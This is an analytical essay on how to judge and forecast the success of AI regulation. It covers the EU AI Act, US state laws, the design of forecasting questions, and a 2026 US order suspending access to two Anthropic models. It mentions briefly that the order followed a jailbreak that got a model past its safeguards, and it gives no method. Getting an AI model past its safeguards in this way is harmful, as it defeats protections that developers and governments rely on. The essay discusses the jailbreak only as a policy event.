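# How to tell whether AI regulation is succeeding or failing: outcomes that can be forecast and checked

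## What does it mean for AI regulation to succeed or fail?

AI regulation is the use of law to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. A jurisdiction's regulatory regime consists of its laws, the official bodies that apply them, the technical standards and the penalties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments' approaches differ. The European Union has one broad statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so federal agencies use their existing powers and the states write many of the binding rules. Britain relies on its existing sector regulators, while Japan and Singapore make heavy use of guidance to industry. China regulates topic by topic, with separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of synthetic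 content and services that imitate human interaction, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

Much of the argument about whether regulation works concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The laws below all apply to them.

| Law | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems; providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and go into many products); anyone engaged in the practices it prohibits | Prohibitions from February 2025; general-purpose model duties from August 2025; several high-risk duties later, on a schedule that the EU revised in 2026 |
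| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | From 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, arrange for human oversight and monitor its performance once it is on the market. Providers of general-purpose models must provide documentation and address copyright, with further duties if a model presents systemic risk. The two state laws are narrower. Both require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

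Many people call laws like these great or terrible, but far fewer say what they expect to see if they are right. What would the world look like in 2030, for example, if AI regulation had gone really well or really badly?

Bank supervisors have at least a partial definition of success. To keep banks safe, the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank supervision, set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, and an auditor can check whether a bank meets it. Banks that met the ratio still failed in 2008, so a number that people can check is not necessarily a good measure. Nobody has agreed on anything similar for AI, partly for technical reasons but more because people want different things from regulation.

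### Success according to whom?

On the risk-prevention view, regulation succeeds mainly if it prevents severe harm from AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, takes roughly this view when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors then want tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is deployed, thresholds that developers or governments set in advance, and a working way to roll back or shut down a system.

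The innovation view is that regulation succeeds mainly if useful AI arrives quickly, cheaply and from many suppliers. Its most powerful advocate is the Trump administration. In January 2025 the White House revoked Executive Order 14110, the previous administration's order on AI safety, security and civil rights. It then issued a new order directing officials to write a plan for American leadership in AI and for removing barriers to its development. The plan, published in July 2025, contains more than 90 actions.

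People who hold the accountability view ask whether regulation protects individual rights and holds powerful firms responsible for their actions. The Biden White House set out much of this view in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles on safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and access to a human alternative. Given these principles, the Biden administration and the one in office three years later would have judged the same AI law quite differently.

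Few people hold one of these views and disregard the other two, but the views can still lead to different judgments of the same event. Suppose a frontier developer plans to launch a model in March, a regulator finds that the company skipped a required safety test, and the launch is delayed until June.

For someone who cares mostly about severe harm, regulation worked if the company's engineers used the three months to find that the model would help a novice build a weapon, and fixed the problem. If they spent the time filling in forms, the delay achieved nothing, and it may even have done damage if officials now believe the model is safer than it is.

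On the innovation view, the three-month delay was a loss from the first day, because programmers, doctors and students went without a better tool. The loss is larger if only the richest companies can afford to wait. An advocate of this view could still accept the delay if it prevented an accident that would have frightened customers away for years, but would want to see the case for that.

Someone who wants accountability would care mainly that a public official could make a powerful company stop, and whether the public learned why. The length of the delay would hardly matter to them. They would rate a quiet arrangement between the company and the regulator poorly, even if it made the model much safer.

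Readers can't tell whether a forecast such as "a regulator will delay a major model release before 2028" is good or bad news until the forecaster says what she counts as success. The forecast may also need a second question about what happens during the delay.

People agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. A law that drives small suppliers out of the market, leaves the chance of a serious accident unchanged and gives injured people no remedy is a bad law on all three views. Outcomes like that are useful to forecast because people who disagree about what success means can still agree that the law has failed if they happen.

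### Four ways to fail

AI regulation can fail because lawmakers write rules that are too weak, too burdensome, or aimed at the wrong thing. It can also fail because the regulated firms capture it, so that it serves their interests.

A weak rule is one that a company can satisfy without changing anything that matters. For example, a law might require companies to employ an AI ethics officer without requiring that the officer be effective. Something similar happens in cybersecurity, where companies spend visibly on protection partly to avoid being sued for negligence, and the spending doesn't necessarily make anyone else much safer. A law without penalties isn't necessarily weak in this sense. Voluntary environmental schemes have sometimes improved what companies do, provided the schemes had clear objectives, independent monitoring and a meaningful sanction. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025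 has no penalties for private companies and relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure. Whether public disclosure hurts a company enough to count as a sanction probably depends on the company.

Heavy rules do more harm than good. The harm is hard to see because nobody records the products that were never released. If a small firm drops a diagnostic tool because it can't pay for the paperwork, the hospital that would have bought the tool may never know.

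Regulation can fail by aiming at the wrong thing. For example, a government worried about both discrimination and extinction risk might pass a law that stops chatbots from making racist remarks but does nothing about extinction risk. (Someone whose main concern is discrimination would consider this law a success.) The law could also make a better one less likely, because the government may feel that it has dealt with the matter once it has passed something with "AI safety" in the title.

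A rule with a sensible aim can still create a perverse incentive. Suppose a government announces that from 2027 it will cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, and that it will set the cap at the largest amount anyone has used by then. Every company now has a reason to do the biggest training run it can manage before the deadline, because a bigger run gives it experience that later rivals can't legally exceed and raises its own cap. The announcement therefore speeds up the growth in computation that the government wanted to limit. Exemptions can also misfire. If military projects are exempt, companies will classify as much research as they can as military, and the research will continue under a security classification that prevents independent researchers from examining its safety. If developers are liable for the harm their models do unless they release them as open source,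 they have a financial reason to release them. People disagree about whether that result would be good, but lawmakers should bring it about only if they intend to.

A government can also deliberately speed up AI development while ignoring safety. It might offer tax breaks to attract AI laboratories, or subsidise so many chip factories that a global glut makes training cheap. This is a serious failure on the risk-prevention view but close to the definition of success on the innovation view. A strict reader might say that a subsidy isn't regulation.

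Capture is the hardest of the four to recognise, because it can look like either of the first two. It usually brings to mind a regulator that goes easy on an industry it has grown close to. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But large firms sometimes prefer strict rules to lenient ones. A company with a thousand lawyers can meet a reporting requirement that would put a ten-person company out of business, so a captured regime may look tough on paper. Who benefits from a rule as written, and who took part when officials wrote it, are better tests of capture than how strict the rule is.

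It is important to tell these failures apart because they call for opposite fixes, but this is difficult when they produce the same results. Suppose a regulator has fined nobody two years after a law took effect. The law might require so little that no company breaks it. The regulator might be short of staff or captured by the industry it regulates. Or the law might have succeeded in getting every company to comply.

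### From a law to its effects

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on this problem for regulation in general as an expert for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. He distinguishes between what regulators do, how the regulated companies behave, and what happens to the underlying problem. He argues that the best indicators (observable evidence people use to judge how well a regime is doing) are almost always those that measure the problem lawmakers set out to solve. But he is cautious about how much such measurements prove. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) reports his view that it takes careful research to pinpoint what any particular procedure achieved.

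AI regulation can be described as a sequence of four steps: a law, a regulator's action, company compliance, and an effect on the world. A duty to report serious AI incidents illustrates this sequence.

The legislature passes the duty. Anyone can confirm this on the same day by reading the statute.

The regulator then has to act on it by opening a channel for reports, publishing guidance on what counts as serious, hiring people who can understand a technical account of a failure, and pursuing companies that don't report. Outsiders can track most of this within a year or two by counting staff, guidance documents and cases.

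Next, companies have to comply, which is harder to check. A company that takes the duty seriously will log failures, train its employees to recognise them and send in reports. One that doesn't will send in fewer, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents or wasn't looking for any.

Finally, something has to improve, as when another developer reads about the failure and fixes the same flaw in its own product before anyone gets hurt. The law exists to prevent such accidents, but its success leaves almost no trace because the accidents don't happen.

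An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence the early links provide. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a law of this kind leads to real action by the regulator, an 80% chance that such action changes what companies do, and an 80% chance that the change reduces harm. If the law can reduce harm only by this route, its chance of success on the day it passes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the regulator then takes real action, the chance rises to 64%. Solid evidence that companies have changed their practices raises it to 80%.

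Each step gives a forecaster useful information. But even if the first three links all hold, there is still a one-in-five chance that nothing got better. These figures are also for a law aimed at the right problem. If the law is aimed at the wrong one, the last of the three figures is close to zero, and we can learn almost nothing about harm from how active the regulator is or how well companies comply.

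Regulators in older fields run into the same difficulty. The Food Standards Agency's *Good Practice Regulatory Change*, which draws on interviews with regulators, describes how they try to quantify the outcomes they want but end up counting outputs, such as how many businesses took part in a programme. Few of them mentioned planning a formal evaluation from the start. This seems to be normal, since the OECD found in 2021 that less than a quarter of its member states systematically assess whether regulations achieve their objectives.

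The interviewees had decent reasons. The effects of rules that protect workers from long-term illness can take decades to appear in health data. Accident reports omit near misses. In fast-moving sectors such as technology, so much else changes that regulators struggle to tell whether their own changes helped.

This last problem is severe for AI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that by late 2024, model answers of the same quality cost less than 1/280 of what they had two years earlier. Someone who took the innovation view and looked only at prices would have to call almost any regulatory regime of those years a success, even though the regimes had very little to do with the fall in prices.

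Another bias is that the costs of regulation tend to be easier to count than its benefits, and researchers have studied them more. A company knows what it paid its compliance department last year, but it is hard to put a figure on a disaster that didn't happen. Britain's National Audit Office warned in 2017 that the benefits of regulation are not easily quantifiable. So in the first years of any AI law, evidence that it is too heavy will probably arrive before evidence that it is working, whichever is true, and readers who forget this will give the early numbers too much weight.

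The usual way around the long wait for outcomes is to use proxies, which are visible early and should move with the outcome. One regulator covered in the Food Standards Agency interviews monitors data on how firms treat their customers and steps in when a firm leaves a complaint unresolved, because a firm that gets small things wrong may also be getting large things wrong. An AI regulator could similarly watch for late filings or incomplete documentation. Sloppy paperwork at an AI company could plausibly predict dangerous models, but someone would have to check, and a well-organised company can still build something dangerous.

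### What country scores measure

Two attempts to grade whole countries on AI governance came out in 2026. A forecaster might use either as a ready-made measure of success, so it matters which links of the chain they cover.

Prabhakar and colleagues examine seven countries (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. They grade each jurisdiction's entire portfolio of official instruments because looking only at the best-known law can be misleading. A statute may create a duty but leave the details to later rules, while a voluntary guideline may describe good practice in more detail but carry no penalty. They assess whether the portfolio governs serious risks, whether the responsible institutions could carry it out, how much of an AI system's lifecycle it covers, and what protection it gives the people affected. They assess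 public benefit and responsible innovation separately. Graders score each sub-criterion on an ordered scale and must tie each score to a specific provision. A country gets no extra credit for having more chips, a bigger economy or more AI engineers.

The framework is careful work, but according to its abstract, it "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes." It grades what a government has put in writing, which covers the first link in the chain and the part of the second that concerns whether a regulator would be able to act.

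The World Internet Conference grades more countries, 24 in all, on their readiness to deal with the risks of frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators under six headings: institutions and organisation; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; risk monitoring and response; accountability; and international coordination. The grades are based on public information up to 31 August 2026. The writing group asks readers not to treat the result as a ranking or as a judgement on any country. The contributors include several large AI companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

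The headings seem to cover later steps in the chain than they do. Under "Verification and compliance", the assessors checked whether a country has arrangements for verifying compliance, not whether companies comply. A country could score well there even if its companies ignored the rules, provided that the arrangements existed and were public.

Within those limits, the results suggest that it is much easier to write standards than to fund the people who will apply them. Institutions and organisation is the strongest area, with 51% of individual grades in the top two tiers, compared with 36% for verification and compliance. There is a similar gap within the strongest area. Sixteen of the 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only seven do as well on the indicator that covers resources, the will to govern and the capacity to implement.

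Incident reporting is one of the weakest areas, with stable arrangements in only six of the 24. This gap matters for measurement as well as safety. A country that doesn't collect reports of AI incidents and near misses has no official count of the harm its laws are supposed to reduce, so its government will have trouble telling, in 2030 or later, whether those laws worked.

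## How is a judgement about regulation turned into a question that can be settled?

"The EU enforces its AI law" is too vague to be judged true or false, because people can disagree about what counts as enforcement. Suppose two people bet on it, and by the end of 2028 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has opened four investigations, sent one company a warning letter and fined nobody. Both could claim in good faith to have won.

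Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to catch this problem before anyone bets. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see every future event, but can't read the question writer's mind, could answer it without asking what the writer meant. Here she would have to ask by when, against whom, and whether a warning letter counts as enforcement.

Most claims about regulation are at first too vague to settle, and fixing them is harder than it looks. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write forecasting questions from news articles and company research. The paper uses the term "proto-question" for a draft whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose for anyone to settle it objectively. The system rewrote 14,073 proto-questions as full questions, then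 discarded nearly nine in ten as duplicates or as not good enough. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions and still rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

### From a claim to a finished question

The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how a question is settled. For the claim about the EU, they need a precise deadline, because "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. They also need an opening date, or a fine from last year could count. For example, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), a question from the think tank RAND's Forecasting Initiative, covers controls that take effect between midnight on 4 November 2025 and 11:59 pm on 31 July 2026, Eastern time. For the EU, a window from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 gives officials two full years.

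Next, "enforces" has to be defined as an observable act with a threshold. The Commission might demand documents, open a case or impose a fine. A fine is the easiest of these to observe, but most people wouldn't call a €5,000 penalty for a late form enforcement, so the question could set a minimum of €10 million. If the minimum were €10 billion, almost no fine would qualify, every sensible forecaster would say No, and nobody would learn anything from the forecasts. The best threshold is usually one that leaves well-informed people disagreeing about the answer.

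Then the writer names a source that will settle the question. Questions often fail at this step. When an expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated, three had no valid answer because data was missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. In the other two, the sources that the question allowed didn't publish the required figure. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, which means cancelling the question and scoring nobody. The historical rate at Metaculus, a large forecasting platform where people write the questions, is about 8%.

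The Commission's own decisions and press releases are the natural source for settling the EU question. But they could be late or incomplete, so the question also needs a fallback rule for what to consult if they fail and what the answer is if every source fails.

Edge cases take the longest. The writer has to decide whether to count a fine if the same decision punishes the company under both the AI Act and a privacy law, or if a court strikes the fine down in 2030, and what to do if the company escapes a fine by promising to change. These choices affect what the question measures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts a rule that has an effective date inside the question's time window, even if officials delay enforcing it. That is reasonable for a question about whether the government made a rule, but someone who wanted to know whether the rule had any force would not count it.

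After all this, the claim about the EU might read as follows.

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, Brussels time, will the European Commission adopt a decision fining a provider of a general-purpose AI model at least €10 million for breaching the EU AI Act? The date of the decision counts, not the date of payment. If the decision also covers other laws, only the part of the fine for the AI Act counts; if it gives no breakdown, the whole fine counts. Later appeals do not change the answer. A settlement without a fine does not count. The answer will be based on the Commission's published decisions and press releases or, if they do not settle the matter, on reports from two independent news organisations that name the company and the amount. If neither source shows such a fine by 31 March 2029, the answer is No.

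The clairvoyant can answer this question, partly because it leaves out most of the original claim, including investigations, warnings, small fines and everything that national authorities do about high-risk systems. A forecaster who cares about those needs more questions to cover them.

### Would the answer tell success from failure?

The clairvoyant could also say at once whether the Commission will publish a press release about AI in 2027. This question is clear but useless for judging the Commission's rules, because the Commission will publish a press release whether or not they are working.

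So a good question must also have an answer whose probability depends on whether regulation is succeeding or failing. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of an outcome if regulation is succeeding divided by its probability if regulation is failing. For the press release, the ratio is almost exactly 1. An outcome is diagnostic if its ratio is well above or well below 1.

Take the €10 million fine, with invented numbers. Someone thinks the EU regime is equally likely to be succeeding or failing. She also thinks there is a 40% chance of such a fine if it is succeeding and a 20% chance if it is failing. The likelihood ratio is 40/20, or 2. To update, she multiplies her odds by the ratio:

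- If the Commission imposes the fine, her odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so her probability of success rises from 50% to 67%.
- If it doesn't, the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. Her odds go to 3:4, and her probability of success falls to 43%.

The absence of a fine changes her estimate less because she thought it likely whether or not the law was working. Her estimates after each result, weighted by the chance of that result, must also average to the 50% she started with. Before the window opens, she gives a fine a 30% chance (the average of 40% and 20%), and 30% of 67 plus 70% of 43 is about 50. This check is useful when people argue that a fine would prove the law is being enforced, while no fine would prove that companies are complying. If either result would raise her confidence in the law, she should have been more confident to begin with.

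The 40% and the 20% come mostly from judgement, with some help from the record of older laws, and from the forecaster's idea of success. Someone with the innovation view might think that large fines are a symptom of rules that nobody can follow, and reverse the two figures. He would also give the fine a 30% chance overall, but if it came, his probability of success would fall from 50% to 33%, while hers would rise to 67%. Because forecasters can agree on how likely a fine is and still disagree about what it would mean, it is worth asking them for both conditional probabilities as well as the overall chance of a fine.

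Outcomes that provide strong evidence tend to be rare. Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance of happening if regulation is succeeding and a 1% chance if it is failing, a ratio of 10. If a forecaster starts at even odds and the outcome happens, her probability that regulation is succeeding rises to 91%. But she should expect the outcome only about one time in eighteen, and if it doesn't happen, her probability falls to just under 48%. One question seldom settles much, so a forecaster who wants a firm verdict has to combine several.

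### A model release, an export order and the word "release"

Even a carefully worded forecasting question can soon prove to have gaps, as one from 2026 did. In one of its regular surveys, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting) when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also put it at 50% by 2030.

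Read as one person's view, these numbers contain other forecasts. If 2028 passes without a restriction, 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in the next two years, which makes a one-in-three chance by 2030. (Medians from a group needn't fit together like this, so it is only a rough reading.)

Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the EU might act first, using powers in Article 93 of the AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others, who expected a long wait, argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product, not whether a company may publish it.

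Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

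FRI's question remained open, though anyone who had read only the headline version would have thought it was settled. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the letter arrived, and the institute ruled that an order issued after a release doesn't restrict the release. The ruling follows the question's wording and is consistent with the view of forecasters who said governments tend to act on products already in use. If the same letter had arrived on 8 June, the question could have settled as Yes within the month, an outcome to which the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028.

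Mythos 5 is a harder case. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Mythos was the version without safeguards, and Anthropic was supplying it privately to trusted organisations. FRI treated both models as released, but someone could argue that a model the public has never been able to use hasn't had an initial public release.

"Release" has another meaning in export law. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the Commerce Department's letter treats remote access to a model, where customers send requests to a copy on the developer's servers, as a "release" that the government can control. Until then, the department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software isn't an export unless technology or source code changes hands. Under the letter's definition, a company releases a model repeatedly as new foreign users gain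 access, whereas under FRI's it releases a model to the public only once.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, a family of models led by Sol, but gave access only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance to get access, but that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Less than two weeks later the administration cleared the models for a broad launch, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as the government lifting "restrictions".

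This time the government did step in before the general release, but it is unclear whether it restricted anything. A person settling the question from headlines would probably say it did, though a close reading of OpenAI's statement might lead them to say it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute had said only that it would watch the news on GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met its criteria.

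Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a question that deals with both problems, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*. It closes at the end of 2026 and covers restrictions imposed before or after a model's release. It counts any restriction that makes a general-purpose language model available to fewer people than before, or than planned. The restriction must be legally required. If OpenAI voluntarily holds back a model because a government body found a problem, that doesn't count, even if OpenAI publicly gives the finding as its reason.

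The writer also excluded ordinary regional restrictions, bans on individual accounts and limits on specialised models, such as one marketed only for cybersecurity. An order still counts if officials withdraw it within 72 hours as a mistake. The answer must be based on official statements or, if there are none, credible reports from at least two independent outlets. If no qualifying event occurs, the answer is No. At one point the price implied a 40% chance, but so few people had traded that it was a poor measure of collective opinion.

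The three questions in this chapter so far would treat similar events quite differently.

| Event | Forecasting Research Institute | Manifold | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US orders one company to restrict a model it has already released | No | Yes, if the company is OpenAI or xAI | No |
| The US orders one company to hold back an unreleased model on safety grounds | Yes | Yes, if the company is OpenAI or xAI | No |
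| A company holds back a model because officials asked | Unclear | No | No |

Every answer in RAND's column is No because its question requires controls that are legally enforceable and apply broadly, not just to a single company or country. None of the three writers made a mistake. RAND's question is about whether the government makes general rules, not whether it ever intervenes. Still, a reader who saw three No answers in a row could easily conclude that the US government had left AI companies alone in June 2026.

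Manifold's question is easy to settle because it requires a legal order, but that requirement may also make it miss the regulation that matters. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal regime with no consistent rules. If they are right, much of American AI regulation could take place through requests that companies don't feel free to refuse. OpenAI received its request a fortnight after the government had shut down a rival's best models with a letter. Manifold's question could stay at No for years while the government regulates companies this way.

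The June order is a fair test of whether a Yes on any of these questions would mean that regulation was going well, because most of the facts are known. The government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the jailbreak exposed only minor software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. On this account, which Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving, the order was a blunder that took a useful tool away from a very large number of people for more than two weeks. But the Center for AI Safety reports that the company then worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and that access returned on 1 July, which suggests the order may have fixed something.

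Someone with the accountability view could be unhappy in either case. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process set out in statute, and that this order met none of those standards.

So a well-run regime might produce a restriction because it had found a real danger, and a badly run one might produce the same restriction in a panic. If the two are about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the question does badly on the second test however well its author drafted it. Asking whether the government publishes its technical grounds within 90 days of an order would probably help, since a regime acting on good evidence has less reason to hide it. (National security could be such a reason, so the ratio wouldn't be enormous.)

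### When only people can judge

No official source will record whether a country's AI rules turned out to be good, so one way to make this a question that can be settled is to appoint judges. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list of several hundred questions that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had commissioned. Many of them rely on a "resolution council", a panel that studies the evidence when a question closes and gives a subjective verdict.

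For some questions, the council only clears up ambiguities, such as whether the EU has passed a regulation openly designed to slow AI progress. For others, its opinion decides the answer. For example, will the council, by a given year, rate the regulatory response of the EU, the US or China as positive or negative for AI risk? Will it rate that response as very lax, lax, stringent or very stringent? If the US or the EU makes leading AI companies report and cap the computing power they use in training, will at least one company break the rules or find a loophole that makes the cap "not very meaningful"?

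These questions are much closer to what people argue about than a question about a €10 million fine. The two ratings are especially useful together, because "very stringent" and "negative" would point to rules that are burdensome or badly aimed, while "very lax" and "negative" would point to weak ones. The loophole question is valuable because no list of edge cases could anticipate every trick a company might try, but a sensible panel could recognise one.

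A council may not know the answer either. One of the hardest questions on the list is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes with much larger training runs. A council could rule on it, but according to the list's notes, it "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters." The same is true of a verdict on whether EU rules reduced AI risk. If no disaster has happened by 2030, the council, like everyone else, still won't know whether one would have happened without the rules.

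Forecasters also have to predict how the judges will rate the regime, as well as what the regime will do. A council that mostly held the innovation view would rate the same regime differently from one that mostly held the risk-prevention view, so the choice of members partly determines the answer. Naming the members and publishing their instructions before forecasting starts would help. Members could also be required to tie each rating to specific facts, as the graders in Prabhakar and colleagues' framework must tie each score to a legal provision. The ratings would still depend on judgement, but outsiders could see where it came in.

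FRI ran into a related difficulty in the first report from its expert panel. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030. The average answer was 23%. FRI then reported this predicted share of the panel as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, which is a different claim.

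Suppose a panel member thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share who will choose "rapid" is therefore 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. Reporting this as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 7 percentage points.

Readers spotted the error and FRI corrected the text, which now gives the figure as the share of panel members expected to choose "rapid". The figure is still hard to interpret, because the question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages and at least one respondent later said that he had misread it. Some respondents probably forecast what would happen, while others forecast how the panel would vote. Asking about the panel was odd but reasonable, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone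 will be able to count the votes and score the forecasts against them. A survey could ask experts what they think will happen, to learn what they believe, and also how the panel will vote, to score their forecasts. Asking both questions would also make sense in a survey on whether experts will consider the EU AI Act a success.

### Scoring the answers

Once a question has an answer, the Brier score measures how far the forecast was from it. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

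Because the error is squared, a forecaster can expect the lowest, and so best, score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says 70%, she can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, for an expected score of 0.30.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the questions from Bosse and colleagues, two 2025 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 0.134 and 0.149. About 29% of the questions resolved as Yes, so a forecaster who knew only that base rate could have said 29% every time and scored about 0.21, which is clearly worse than either model. On a set of questions where 95% of the answers were No, 0.134 would be a poor score, because saying 5% every time would score below 0.05.

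A single result is very little evidence of whether a forecast was sensible. A forecast of 25% on FRI's release question, made in June 2026, will score 0.06 if the question is still at No when its 2028 deadline passes and 0.56 if a restriction comes in time, but neither score would show whether 25% was sensible when the forecast was made.

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes a long record. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first scores better by an average of only 0.01 per question, and luck typically shifts the gap on a single question by about nine times that much. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach two standard errors, the usual statistical threshold for distinguishing a difference from chance. AI regulation produces far fewer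 independent questions in a year, because one election or serious accident could decide dozens of them at once.

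## Do the rules stay in force, and are they enforced?

A law can only do good while it is in force. Whether it stays in force is the easiest indicator to check, but it is harder to interpret, because lawmakers postpone and rewrite good laws as well as bad ones.

The Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. On the risk-prevention view, the revocation took away one of the government's few sources of information about frontier models, while on the innovation view it removed a burden. But a president can revoke any predecessor's executive order, so the revocation is better evidence of how fragile executive orders are than of how well this one worked.

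### When is a delay a repair?

The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is harder to interpret. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal would have moved the duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards and the system for checking compliance were ready. The final version sets fixed dates instead. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

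A delay looks like a repair if lawmakers can name the missing piece, someone is building it, and the duties come back intact on a fixed date. The Omnibus does fairly well on this test. Companies can't easily show that they comply with a rule before anyone has written the standards for it. The Commission is also using the extra time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027, and has asked for volunteers to try it. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

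The timing was much worse, because the amended text took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had bet on a delay came out ahead. Both will remember this when they decide how to prepare in 2027. The accountability camp had objected in September 2025, when 31 organisations wrote to the Commission asking it not to delay the Act, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*.

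A second delay would be much stronger evidence of failure than the first, because missing standards would be a weaker excuse by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a second general delay is 20% if the EU regime is succeeding and 60% if it is failing. The likelihood ratio for a delay is one third, so a forecaster who started with a 50% probability that the regime is succeeding would drop to 25% after a delay, or rise to 67% if the duties applied on time. Someone with the innovation view who thinks the duties are badly designed might welcome a second delay, and would need different numbers.

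### Preemption after the midterms

Congress can also preempt American state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state statute, though, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

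The midterm elections of November 2026 made a simple ban on state AI laws less likely. According to Financial Times reporting summarised by Uuk, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. From January 2027, a bill that cancels state laws will need Democratic votes. A bill that Democrats write alone will need Trump's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Most likely, neither side's bill will become law and the state laws will stay in force through 2027, subject to lawsuits.

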